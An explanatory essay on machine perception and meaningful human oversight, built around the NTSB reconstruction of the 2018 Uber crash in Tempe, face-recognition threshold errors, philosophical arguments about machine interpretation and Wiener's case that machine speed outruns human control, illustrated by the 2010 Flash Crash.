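# Automated perception, decision speed and meaningful human oversight

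## How machine perception leads to a decision, and where a person can intervene

Cars, weapons and police databases increasingly rely on machine perception, the conversion of sensor data such as camera or radar signals into labels, positions or scores that a system can act on. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person watches the system or checks its outputs and steps in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and militaries often ask for this oversight to be "meaningful". The law has its own tests for that word, but in plain terms it means the people in charge have the information, time, competence and authority to change what the system does. There is dispute over whether they can have all of these in practice. A fatal road accident in 2018 raises most of the issues.

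### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and cameras (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

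The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
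| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software used an object's label to predict where it would go. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane received the "goal" of travelling along that lane, and the software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions. An object labelled "other" received no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, and with them the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. When a label with a goal persisted briefly, the software predicted that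 she would travel straight along the neighbouring lane. Even the correct label would have helped only partly, because the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing. It could predict such a crossing only from their observed movement, and only if it kept them labelled as pedestrians throughout.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g). Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, during which the software held back the brakes while it rechecked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. No alert sounded when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the collision was unavoidable.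 The software was designed to use maximum braking only if that could prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Uber's rules required the driver to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet logged no interaction at that point. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

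The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That is the intervention window, the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. The agency gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

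Critics of automation complain that such systems process sensor data without grasping what a scene means in context, and that they act on the data faster than people can understand what is happening. The Tempe record is relevant to both complaints, though it doesn't fit them neatly. The sensors had registered Herzberg for more than five seconds, and a driver who was watching would have had a short time to intervene.

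### From sensor reading to action

Most automated perception follows the same steps as the Uber car. First, a sensor takes a reading. A lidar unit, for instance, sends out a pulse of light and times the echo. Software then turns the reading into numbers. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after two-thirds of a microsecond has travelled 200 metres, out and back from an object 100 metres away. Many echoes together give an object's position and rough shape, and the change between one sweep and the next gives its speed and heading. A classifier, usually trained on examples, then gives these numbers a label or a score for how well they fit a pattern. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A yes triggers an action, such as braking the car, sounding an alarm or adding a photograph to a list of suspects.

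Face matching is a simpler example of a threshold than driving. British police can submit a picture of an unknown person to the Police National Database, where software compares it with stored custody photographs and gives each comparison a score. For example, a photograph that scores 0.82 would go to an officer as a possible match if the threshold were 0.80, but the officer would never see it if the threshold were 0.85.

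*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured how errors change as the threshold moves. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among roughly 180,000 stored images, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. The results below are converted to errors per 1,000 searches.

| Threshold | Person in the database, but missed | Person not in the database, but "matched" to someone |
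|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Engineers call the first kind of error a false negative, or missed detection, and the second a false positive, or false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 almost eliminates the misses, but nearly a third of the searches for people who are not there then produce a wrong candidate. The exact figures are specific to this software and these photographs, which were mostly clear and well posed. The laboratory notes that police images vary more and may need a different setting. The false match rate also differed by race. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 9.9 percent for searches with pictures of Black women and 0.1 percent for those with pictures of white women.

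Which error is worse depends on what the system is used for. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, compares banking with medicine in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If a bank wrongly flags a legitimate payment as fraud, the customer is annoyed, but if a scan misses breast cancer, the patient may die. Uber's one-second pause made a similar trade-off, with fewer needless emergency stops but later braking in real emergencies.

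Someone has to choose the match threshold, and others can contest the choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold on the national database after a 2024 review found higher rates of wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. To judge either decision, one would need to know how many of the lost leads were correct, and the two percentages do not show this.

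Software that works from records instead of sensor readings follows the same steps. A lender's software turns an applicant's income and payment history into numbers, combines them into a credit score and compares the score with a cut-off for refusal. In insurance, the score may instead set the premium on a sliding scale with no cut-off, so a small change in the score changes the premium slightly. According to the EDPS, Polish employment offices used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers by age, education and work history into three categories, each with a different level of support.

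None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the EDPS also counts systems that follow fixed, pre-written rules as automated decision-making. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with the income in tax records, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice. Unlike in the car example, people have done much of the describing before the software starts. The calculation leaves out anything that does not fit into a box on a form.

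### In, on and out of the loop

The common vocabulary for a person's place in this chain comes largely from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorts robotic weapons by how much a person has to do with each use of force. The definitions carry over to other systems with little change:

- **In the loop:** the system acts only when a person approves the action.
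- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the system acts with no human part in what it does while it runs.

Official terms do not always match these. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a human supervisor. For AI in general, the European Commission lists human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop among the forms of oversight, and adds "human-in-command", under which people also decide whether and when to use a system.

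The Uber driver was on the loop because the car could act without needing her approval, but she could take over at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. A police face search puts officers in the loop because the software returns candidates and nothing further happens until someone has looked at them.

Some systems are harder to classify. According to a US Army publication, the operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, "certifies" the target, which would put that person in the loop. The military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, described the operator's role as a veto that lasts half a second, which is closer to on the loop. Human Rights Watch calls C-RAM automatic but does not call it fully autonomous. Under its general rule, however, a weapon counts as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited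 that the person is effectively out of the loop. Classification under that rule depends on what the person can actually do in the time available, not on their formal role.

The same difficulty arises with civilian decision support systems, which recommend or score while a person formally decides. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending and left the decision on custody or rehabilitation to officers. Automated decision-making, by contrast, involves no human, or only a human whose involvement does not affect the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, can blur the line between the two. The EDPS therefore recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

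### Before, during and after

"The loop" describes a person's part while a system is running. People can also intervene before deployment, by choosing the sensors, labels and thresholds and deciding where the system may operate, and afterwards, by checking what it has done.

Much of what went wrong in Tempe goes back to choices Uber made before the drive. Its software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road if they were away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its driver training used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking active. The car avoided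 her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

During operation, someone like the Uber driver oversees the system, or a reviewer checks individual outputs before or soon after they take effect. The EDPS regards this as potentially the most consequential stage, because the person can still stop an output before it harms anyone. The C-RAM operator has half a second to intervene, whereas an official who checks a debt notice before it goes out could in principle take days.

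After a system has made its decisions, people can audit it, review a sample of those decisions, hear appeals or investigate an accident. Sampling makes checks practical when there are too many cases to read, but errors in unsampled cases can go unnoticed. The EDPS also notes that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone reviews a decision. Uber filmed its drivers but seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed footage of the driver involved.

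People can use what they learn from one deployment to change the settings for the next. After the crash, Uber rewrote the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and it removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people and a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

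## The argument that machines process images without interpreting them

Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg a series of labels but never identified what an attentive driver could have seen, a woman walking a bicycle across a dark road. Critics of automation argue from cases like this one that machines process images without interpreting them, that is, without grasping what a scene means in its context. Some of these critics appeal to the French theorist Paul Virilio (1932–2018), though his own argument was different.

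### Virilio's vision machine

Virilio, who taught architecture and wrote mainly about war, cities and speed, set out the argument in *La Machine de vision* (1988), published in English as *The Vision Machine* in 1994. Its fifth chapter, as Mariutti recounts in *O enigma de Paul Virilio* (2024), opens with a remark supposedly made by the painter Paul Klee: "Now objects perceive me." Virilio thought this had become literally true, because computer-controlled cameras and sensors could recognise shapes and respond to events with nobody watching.

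Virilio's argument begins with the automation of perception. A telescope or a film camera extends what people can see, but somebody still has to look through the eyepiece or at the screen. In a vision machine, the computer does the looking too. Virilio called this *vision sans regard*, vision without a gaze, which was translated into English as "sightless vision". A gaze belongs to someone who looks from a particular place and to whom things appear. In his view, an automatic system has sensors and a program but no such viewer.

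The machine also has nothing that people would recognise as a picture. A computer handles a picture, a sound or a movement statistically, as a series of coded pulses. It can store the pulses, rework them and send them to another machine without turning them back into something visible. Virilio therefore thought that the word "image" was empty here and perhaps deceptive, as Goeting notes in *Seeing the World Through Machinic Eyes*. A self-driving car, for example, converts lidar echoes into positions and then predicted paths, all as numbers, and can brake without producing a picture.

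Virilio concluded from this that, without graphic or video output, automatic perception would work as a kind of *imaginaire machinique*, or "mechanized imaginary", from which we would be totally excluded. An imaginary is the stock of images through which someone pictures the world. He compared the machine's images to a foreigner's mental pictures, which are an enigma to us.

The last step concerns time. For Virilio, to see is to foresee. Mariutti illustrates this with a pedestrian on a busy street, who has to remember where the cars were and estimate where they will be. Automatic perception does something similar with statistics, projecting a range of possible next moments from the present one faster than people can follow. Virilio pointed out that every picture takes up some time. A photograph with too short an exposure shows nothing recognisable, and human sight misses whatever passes more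 quickly than the brain can process it. Telescopes made up for the eye's limited reach in space. Virilio wrote that vision machines would replace people in some very fast operations because human sight lacks "depth of time". His example was a missile on a radar screen. The screen shows the missile's present position and also a little of its future, because the missile is already on its way to a target.

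Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about the speed of machines decades before Virilio. Virilio saw the problem as starting in perception, before there is any decision for a person to approve or stop. The media theorist Mark Hansen, in *New Philosophy for New Media* (2004), took Virilio to mean that people risk dropping out of the "perceptual loop" altogether.

The Tempe crash fits this account only partly. The software acted on numbers that nobody was reading at the time, but investigators later recovered its labels and predicted paths from the logs, to a tenth of a second. Its imaginary was therefore an enigma only while the car was moving. An attentive driver would also have had time to react. A C-RAM operator's half-second window for a veto is closer to what Virilio had in mind. His enigma is also more convincing for a classifier trained on examples, because anyone can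 read the label but nobody can make sense of the many thousands of learned numbers that produced it.

### What Virilio grants and what he denies

Virilio did not hold that machines cannot interpret. In a passage that Dernbach quotes in *Hacking the Vision Machine* (2014), he wrote of a machine capable of "completely interpreting the visual field". He was reporting engineers' promises in the form of a question, so the passage alone does not show that he believed them. But in *The Accident of Art* (2005), a book of conversations with Sylvère Lotringer, he said in his own voice that an automatic door sees him and "interprets my passing-by". Armitage's dictionary entry *Vision Machine* (2026) also describes a merger of camera and computer that can "see" and "interpret", and keeps both words in quotation marks.

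Virilio denied that anyone is looking, that the machine's contents are images in the ordinary sense, and that people can share them. He compared these contents to a foreigner's mental pictures, which exist and mean something to the foreigner but are inaccessible to us. If he had thought there was nothing inside the machine but arithmetic, he would have had no enigma to write about. Yet he also insisted that the machine works with coded pulses, and the two ideas are hard to reconcile.

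Later writers tend to mention the pulses but leave out the enigma. Goeting, who writes about computer vision in art, paraphrases Virilio as observing that computers process data more than they look at images. She warns that words such as "interpretation" blur the difference between people and machines. Following Hansen, she argues that human perception depends on a body. Touch, the sense of one's own posture, memories of earlier encounters and the passage of time all affect what a person sees and makes of it, and a computer has none of these. Yet she seems to find the word hard to avoid herself, since in the sentence before the paraphrase she writes that computer vision "sees and interprets the world quite differently".

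Her example of the difference is *Postcards from Google Earth*, a series of screenshots by the artist Clement Valla in which bridges sag into the valleys they are supposed to cross. Google's software finds matching features in overlapping photographs, calculates depth from them and builds a three-dimensional model of the ground. It then lays the photographs over the model, so where the model follows the valley floor, the picture of the bridge does too. Valla first took the sagging bridges for glitches but came to see them as the logical result of the procedure. Each step had worked as designed, and none depended on knowing what a bridge is for. This is a clear case of processing without interpretation, but it concerns only one program and leaves open what a different program could do.

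The two versions of the complaint call for different remedies. On Virilio's version, the machine may interpret a scene well, but people can neither inspect its interpretation nor keep up with it. Better displays, fuller logs and slower operation would all help. If the later critics are right, a better display only gives people a clearer view of an output that fails to capture what the scene means, and someone still has to interpret the scene.

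### Images that nobody needs to look at

The German filmmaker Harun Farocki (1944–2014) used the term "operational images" for images that form part of a technical operation and are not made to depict something for a viewer. His three-part video work *Eye/Machine* (2001–2003) gathers such images from weapons, factories and laboratories. A missile's guidance system, for example, may steer by comparing its camera's view of a bridge with a stored picture of the same bridge, and this works even if no one ever sees the images.

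Farocki's term "operational image" is useful because it describes what an image is for without making any claim about what happens inside the machine. Such an image can succeed or fail at its task even if no one has settled whether the machine understood it.

Farocki's own material complicates this argument because, as the American artist Trevor Paglen noticed, it had been translated for human viewers. In *Operational Images*, Paglen (2014) recalls his confusion on first seeing the third part of *Eye/Machine*, in which arrows show how a robot finds its way, dashes trace the course of a cruise missile and green boxes follow moving objects. He later realised that the machines did not need these marks, since a program can track an object without drawing a box around it.

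When Paglen tried to update the work, he spent about six months contacting laboratories and companies and found that they rarely produced such translations any more. He concluded that operational images had become "literally invisible", and that most of the world's images were probably already of this kind. He gives no count, and unanswered or unhelpful phone calls are weak evidence about images in general. He blames the invisibility on military and corporate secrecy as well as the way the machines work. The distinction matters because a court or regulator can order a company to open its files, but a person still could not take in a table of numbers at a glance.

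His point about the boxes is sounder, and it applies to anyone who supervises a system through a screen. A green box labelled "pedestrian" shows the viewer the software's classification, but not which features of the scene led to it or how close the software came to a different one.

Some images made for machines to read are still created by people and intended for people. Goeting describes a pattern of 324 light and dark squares, 160 metres across, that the designer Bernhard Hopfengärtner mowed into a German wheat field in 2006. Visitors on the ground could smell the wheat and hear the wind in it but could not read the pattern. Software could decode it from an aerial photograph as "Hello, world!" But Hopfengärtner had encoded the message, and he intended people to find it on Google Earth.

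The media theorist Jussi Parikka extends Farocki's idea in *Operational Images* (2023). He uses the term "invisual", taken from Adrian Mackenzie and Anna Munster, for images that are used as data. They are measured and compared across large collections, so how any one of them looks hardly matters. Invisual images can still be visible. The custody photographs in a police database, for example, are ordinary portraits that an officer could look at. But face search software works on numbers derived from the portraits, and looking at them one at a time would not reveal how the software ranks them. Parikka also traces the practice back to photogrammetry, the nineteenth-century technique of taking measurements from photographs, which suggests that using images as data is older than the computer.

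### Why processing might fall short of understanding

None of this shows that a machine cannot interpret images, since an image that no person sees might still mean something to the system that uses it. Showing that a machine cannot interpret requires an argument about understanding itself, and four thinkers have made influential arguments of this kind. Three of them wrote before today's image classifiers existed, and only some of their reasoning concerns how well a machine performs.

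The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that programs fail because they have no way to determine which facts are relevant. AI programs of his day represented the world as separate facts and applied rules to them. But which facts matter depends on the situation, so a program needs further rules for recognising what sort of situation it is in. Those rules also have exceptions that depend on the situation, so they need further rules, without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation before they start to reason about it. They have bodies, habits and purposes, and they notice what matters without following a rule.

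Uber's rule about pedestrians away from crosswalks failed in this way, and Uber fixed it after the crash. Dreyfus would presumably have answered that the list of exceptions can never be complete, since the next pedestrian may be chasing a dog or waving traffic around a fallen tree.

Most machine perception systems now learn from examples and have few hand-written rules about what things look like, which weakens this form of the argument. Dreyfus addressed this change in a 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He argued that any set of examples fits many generalisations, and that a network will reliably pick the ones people would pick only if it shares human needs and something like a human body. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs, until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in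 different weather from those without. Nobody has traced the original experiment, and it may never have happened, but researchers have since documented many real cases of the same mistake. Dreyfus's argument is most vulnerable here, because such mistakes can often be found and corrected. He predicts that systems that aren't involved in the world as humans are will keep going wrong in open-ended situations, and a system that stopped doing so would be evidence against him.

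**Meaning.** John Searle's argument would stand even if the machine never made a mistake. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, also an American philosopher, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer that runs a program is in the same position. Searle later condensed the reasoning into a few steps:

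1. A program works on symbols by their form alone.
2. Understanding requires that the symbols mean something to whoever has them.
3. Form alone is not enough to produce meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce understanding.

An early objection to Searle's Chinese room argument was that a computer's symbols would connect with things in the world if the computer sat inside a robot with cameras and motors. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more characters, and that he need not even know they came from a camera. By the same reasoning, the label "pedestrian" in a car's software has meaning only for the people who wrote it or read it.

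Most critics attack the third step. The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. His opponents think this assumes what he needs to prove, because the memorised program might support an understanding that is not his. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but it has limited bearing on safety. Searle accepts that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to make more errors than a person.

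In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought it could lead to automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgment. He argued that judgment comes from living a human life, with a body, a childhood and obligations to other people.

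Weizenbaum accepted that computers might become intelligent in their own way, but he objected to what people would hand over to them. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum considered the question itself obscene. He thought a computer should not pass sentence even if it had all of a judge's knowledge. Greater accuracy does not answer this objection. The objection applies much more strongly to the Durham police tool, which helped officers decide which suspects to offer rehabilitation instead of prosecution, than to emergency braking, where few people would mind what applied the brakes as long as the car stopped in time.

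**Reckoning and judgment.** In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith makes a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment, with a focus on deep learning. Reckoning is the calculation and pattern-matching that computers do, often superbly. Judgment is deliberate thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsive to the actual situation. Smith considers deep learning a real advance over the programs Dreyfus attacked, because it doesn't assume that the world is already divided into neat objects. But he argues that deep learning systems have no stake in the difference between a representation and the thing it represents. In his view, a system that judges must treat its representations as being about a world that can prove them wrong, and must care when they are wrong.

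The Tempe crash illustrates this. Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, as though one object had vanished and another had taken its place. A human driver who can't tell whether the shape ahead is a bicycle or a shopping cart still has no doubt that it is one object and that hitting it would be terrible. Uber has since corrected this fault, but Smith could reply that the engineers exercised the judgment and the car now reckons better. That reply is consistent but hard to test, because almost any improvement in performance could be attributed to better reckoning.

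### Replies

Some replies reject the division between people and machines. In "Machinic Vision" (1999), the American scholar John Johnston argued that Virilio could see technology only as an alien prosthesis that intrudes on the body's natural capacities and disorients people. Johnston proposed the term "machinic vision" for an environment of machines and people working together, and for perceptions that can be fully understood only in relation to it. When a radiologist reads a scan, for example, the image would make little sense to someone who knew nothing of the scanner, and it is of little use without someone trained to read it. If much of human seeing already works like this, people never had a purely human viewpoint from which machines could exclude them.

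Mariutti, of the University of Campinas in Brazil, builds on Johnston. He credits Virilio with foreseeing, in the 1980s, a form of perception based on statistics and prediction, but thinks Virilio went too far in supposing that the machines' imaginary would become fully independent and leave people out. Mariutti points out that people actively help train image-recognition systems, and that newer interfaces use sound, vibration and touch as well as screens.

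Mariutti also describes the machine's internal representations, which Virilio could only guess at. A trained system turns each word, sound or image into a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space of many dimensions. Things that are alike in the training data end up close together, so "cat" lies near "dog". In one language model he cites, "cat" is a list of 300 numbers. Nobody can picture 300 dimensions, but engineers can reduce them to two or three and chart which items cluster. This loses a lot of information, and Mariutti accepts that people cannot follow how the largest systems reach their results. He considers the border between human and machine perception porous, and machine perception still partly an enigma.

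He cites the limits of computer vision as further evidence of that border. A sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier mistake the sign for another, and infrared lamps can blind some face-recognition cameras. His most familiar example, the CAPTCHA puzzle that web users solve to prove they are human, is now outdated. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their software could solve all the picture puzzles in a widely used Google version.

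These replies weaken Virilio's prediction more than his description. People label the training pictures and choose the settings before the system runs. That work doesn't help a driver or an operator understand what the software is doing at a given moment, and Virilio was describing this exclusion.

In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, the American critical theorist Douglas Kellner calls Virilio's conception of technology "excessively one-sided". Kellner argues that Virilio concentrated so heavily on war that he missed how computers and new media can free people and spread power more widely. Kellner also thinks this focus produced some of Virilio's most valuable work, on weapons and vision machines. The criticism is partly fair, because missile guidance is a poor model for a system that flags possible tumours for a doctor, who may have time to look again. But Kellner's criticism concerns whether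 such machines do good or harm, and a machine could do a great deal of good without interpreting anything.

Functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and others developed in the 1960s, offers a reply to this argument. It defines a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to, regardless of what the system is made of. On this view, interpreting a street scene means being able to do a certain range of things with it. Someone who understands that a woman is pushing a bicycle across the road can predict where she will be in two seconds, expect her to stop or hurry if a horn sounds, and revise all this if she turns out to be a cardboard figure. For a functionalist, a system that could do all of that, in unfamiliar scenes as well as familiar ones, would be interpreting them, because interpretation requires nothing more.

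The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table, and few people would call that intelligent. Most functionalists agree, because they care how a system produces its behaviour as well as what the behaviour is. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a system has interpreted an image. The evidence is stronger if the system also copes when the scene changes in ways its training did not cover, and if the same internal states guide its predictions, actions and corrections.

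The reply also makes interpretation a matter of degree. Google's mapping software had no grasp of bridges. A program that kept the roadway level would have a little, and one that could also work out that a flooded bridge will delay an ambulance would have more. Searle would deny that any of them understands anything, and no performance test could change his mind. But evidence can help resolve the functionalist's disagreement with Dreyfus, because both make claims about what a system will do in situations nobody prepared it for.

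## The argument that speed defeats human control

A machine that interpreted every scene correctly would still be hard to supervise if it acted before people could understand what it was doing. Norbert Wiener made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). Virilio later located the problem in perception, but Wiener was concerned with control, the ability to change what a machine does in time to make a difference.

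### Wiener's argument

Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that a machine could produce nothing its makers had not put in, and that people could therefore step in and change its course at any time. His counterexample was a kind of checkers program that learned from the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, sometimes with tactics that person had not foreseen.

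Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build. But this could take years or even generations, and the machine may have finished its task long before then. People can still criticise what it did, but too late to prevent it. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees so slowly that the car has already run into a wall.

Wiener argued that an off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. He described human action as "feedback action", in which people do something, observe the result and correct themselves. He compared an operator who lacks information about the result to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because the brain receives no information about the body's position. Wiener considered losing the information that makes movement useful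 as serious as paralysis.

The machine only has to be faster than people, not more intelligent. Wiener's example is a bottle factory that involves hardly any intelligence. If someone programs it for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is fast only in comparison with how slowly the owner learns of the problem. Wiener thought similar trouble would arise wherever two controllers worked together on very different time scales, whichever was faster.

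Speed alone does not defeat human control, however. A car's airbag system decides whether to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, yet few people would say that drivers have lost control of their airbags. Engineers studied and tested the system beforehand, so they understood how it would behave before it had to act. Wiener's argument applies to machines whose behaviour people have not worked out in advance, either because the machines learn or because they meet conditions that nobody tested. Wiener reached a similar conclusion, writing that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

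### The timing condition

Wiener gave no formula, but his argument can be put as a condition. A person can prevent a harm only if:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window*

In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to do all of this. The actual driver looked up so late that this time had passed before she began to steer.

Designers can shorten some of these times, but only so far. An alarm helps people notice, a clear display helps them understand, and a rehearsed procedure leaves them less to decide. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) gives two benchmarks. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically respond. The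 C-RAM operator has half a second to veto, which is less than either, so the veto can work only if the operator has more or less decided before that half-second starts.

People can fail to intervene in time because a single event is over too quickly, or because there are too many decisions, even if each one would leave plenty of time. Adding staff would help with the second problem, which makes it partly a question of money. It does not help with the first, since a hundred people watching the same screen are hardly faster than one.

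### Events that are too fast

On May 6, 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4 percent fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few traders wanted to keep what they were buying. The program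 finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

At 2:45:28 the futures price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second, including six points in the last five milliseconds. No person could have responded in that time, and an automatic five-second pause in trading interrupted the fall. But the selling program had already been running for 13 minutes. The firm could have given it a price limit beforehand, or switched it off if someone had understood what it was doing to the market.

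The regulators' account also shows that pausing to think can cause harm. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could assess the situation. During these pauses, few buyers remained, and some shares sold for a cent. Wiener's operator only has to switch the machine off at the right moment, but in a market other people may be relying on the machine to keep running.

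Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that very fast crashes are common on a smaller scale. For their 2012 preprint, they searched US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about a dozen per trading day. One crash lasted 25 milliseconds.

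The sizes of these events fitted a power law when the events lasted more than a second. A power law here is a regular relationship between the size of a price move and its rarity, and researchers also find it over longer periods. The fit broke down when the analysis included events shorter than about 950 milliseconds for upward spikes and 650 milliseconds for crashes. Because these durations are close to human reaction times, Johnson and colleagues concluded that the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone.

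Their explanation is that very fast traders crowd into the same few strategies. In their model, traders choose strategies that respond to the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) strategies. Very fast programs have little time to process past prices, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 100 traders average about six to a strategy. Those six buy or sell at the same moment, and the price moves sharply. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, so most of the 100 traders act alone and their trades tend to cancel out.

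The group had prices but did not know who had made the trades, so it inferred from the timing that no people were involved. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, give reason to doubt the group's explanation. Using nearly the same definition of an event, they found 526 events among 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from a single day in 2021, when 444 events occurred in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet against a stock rush to buy it back.

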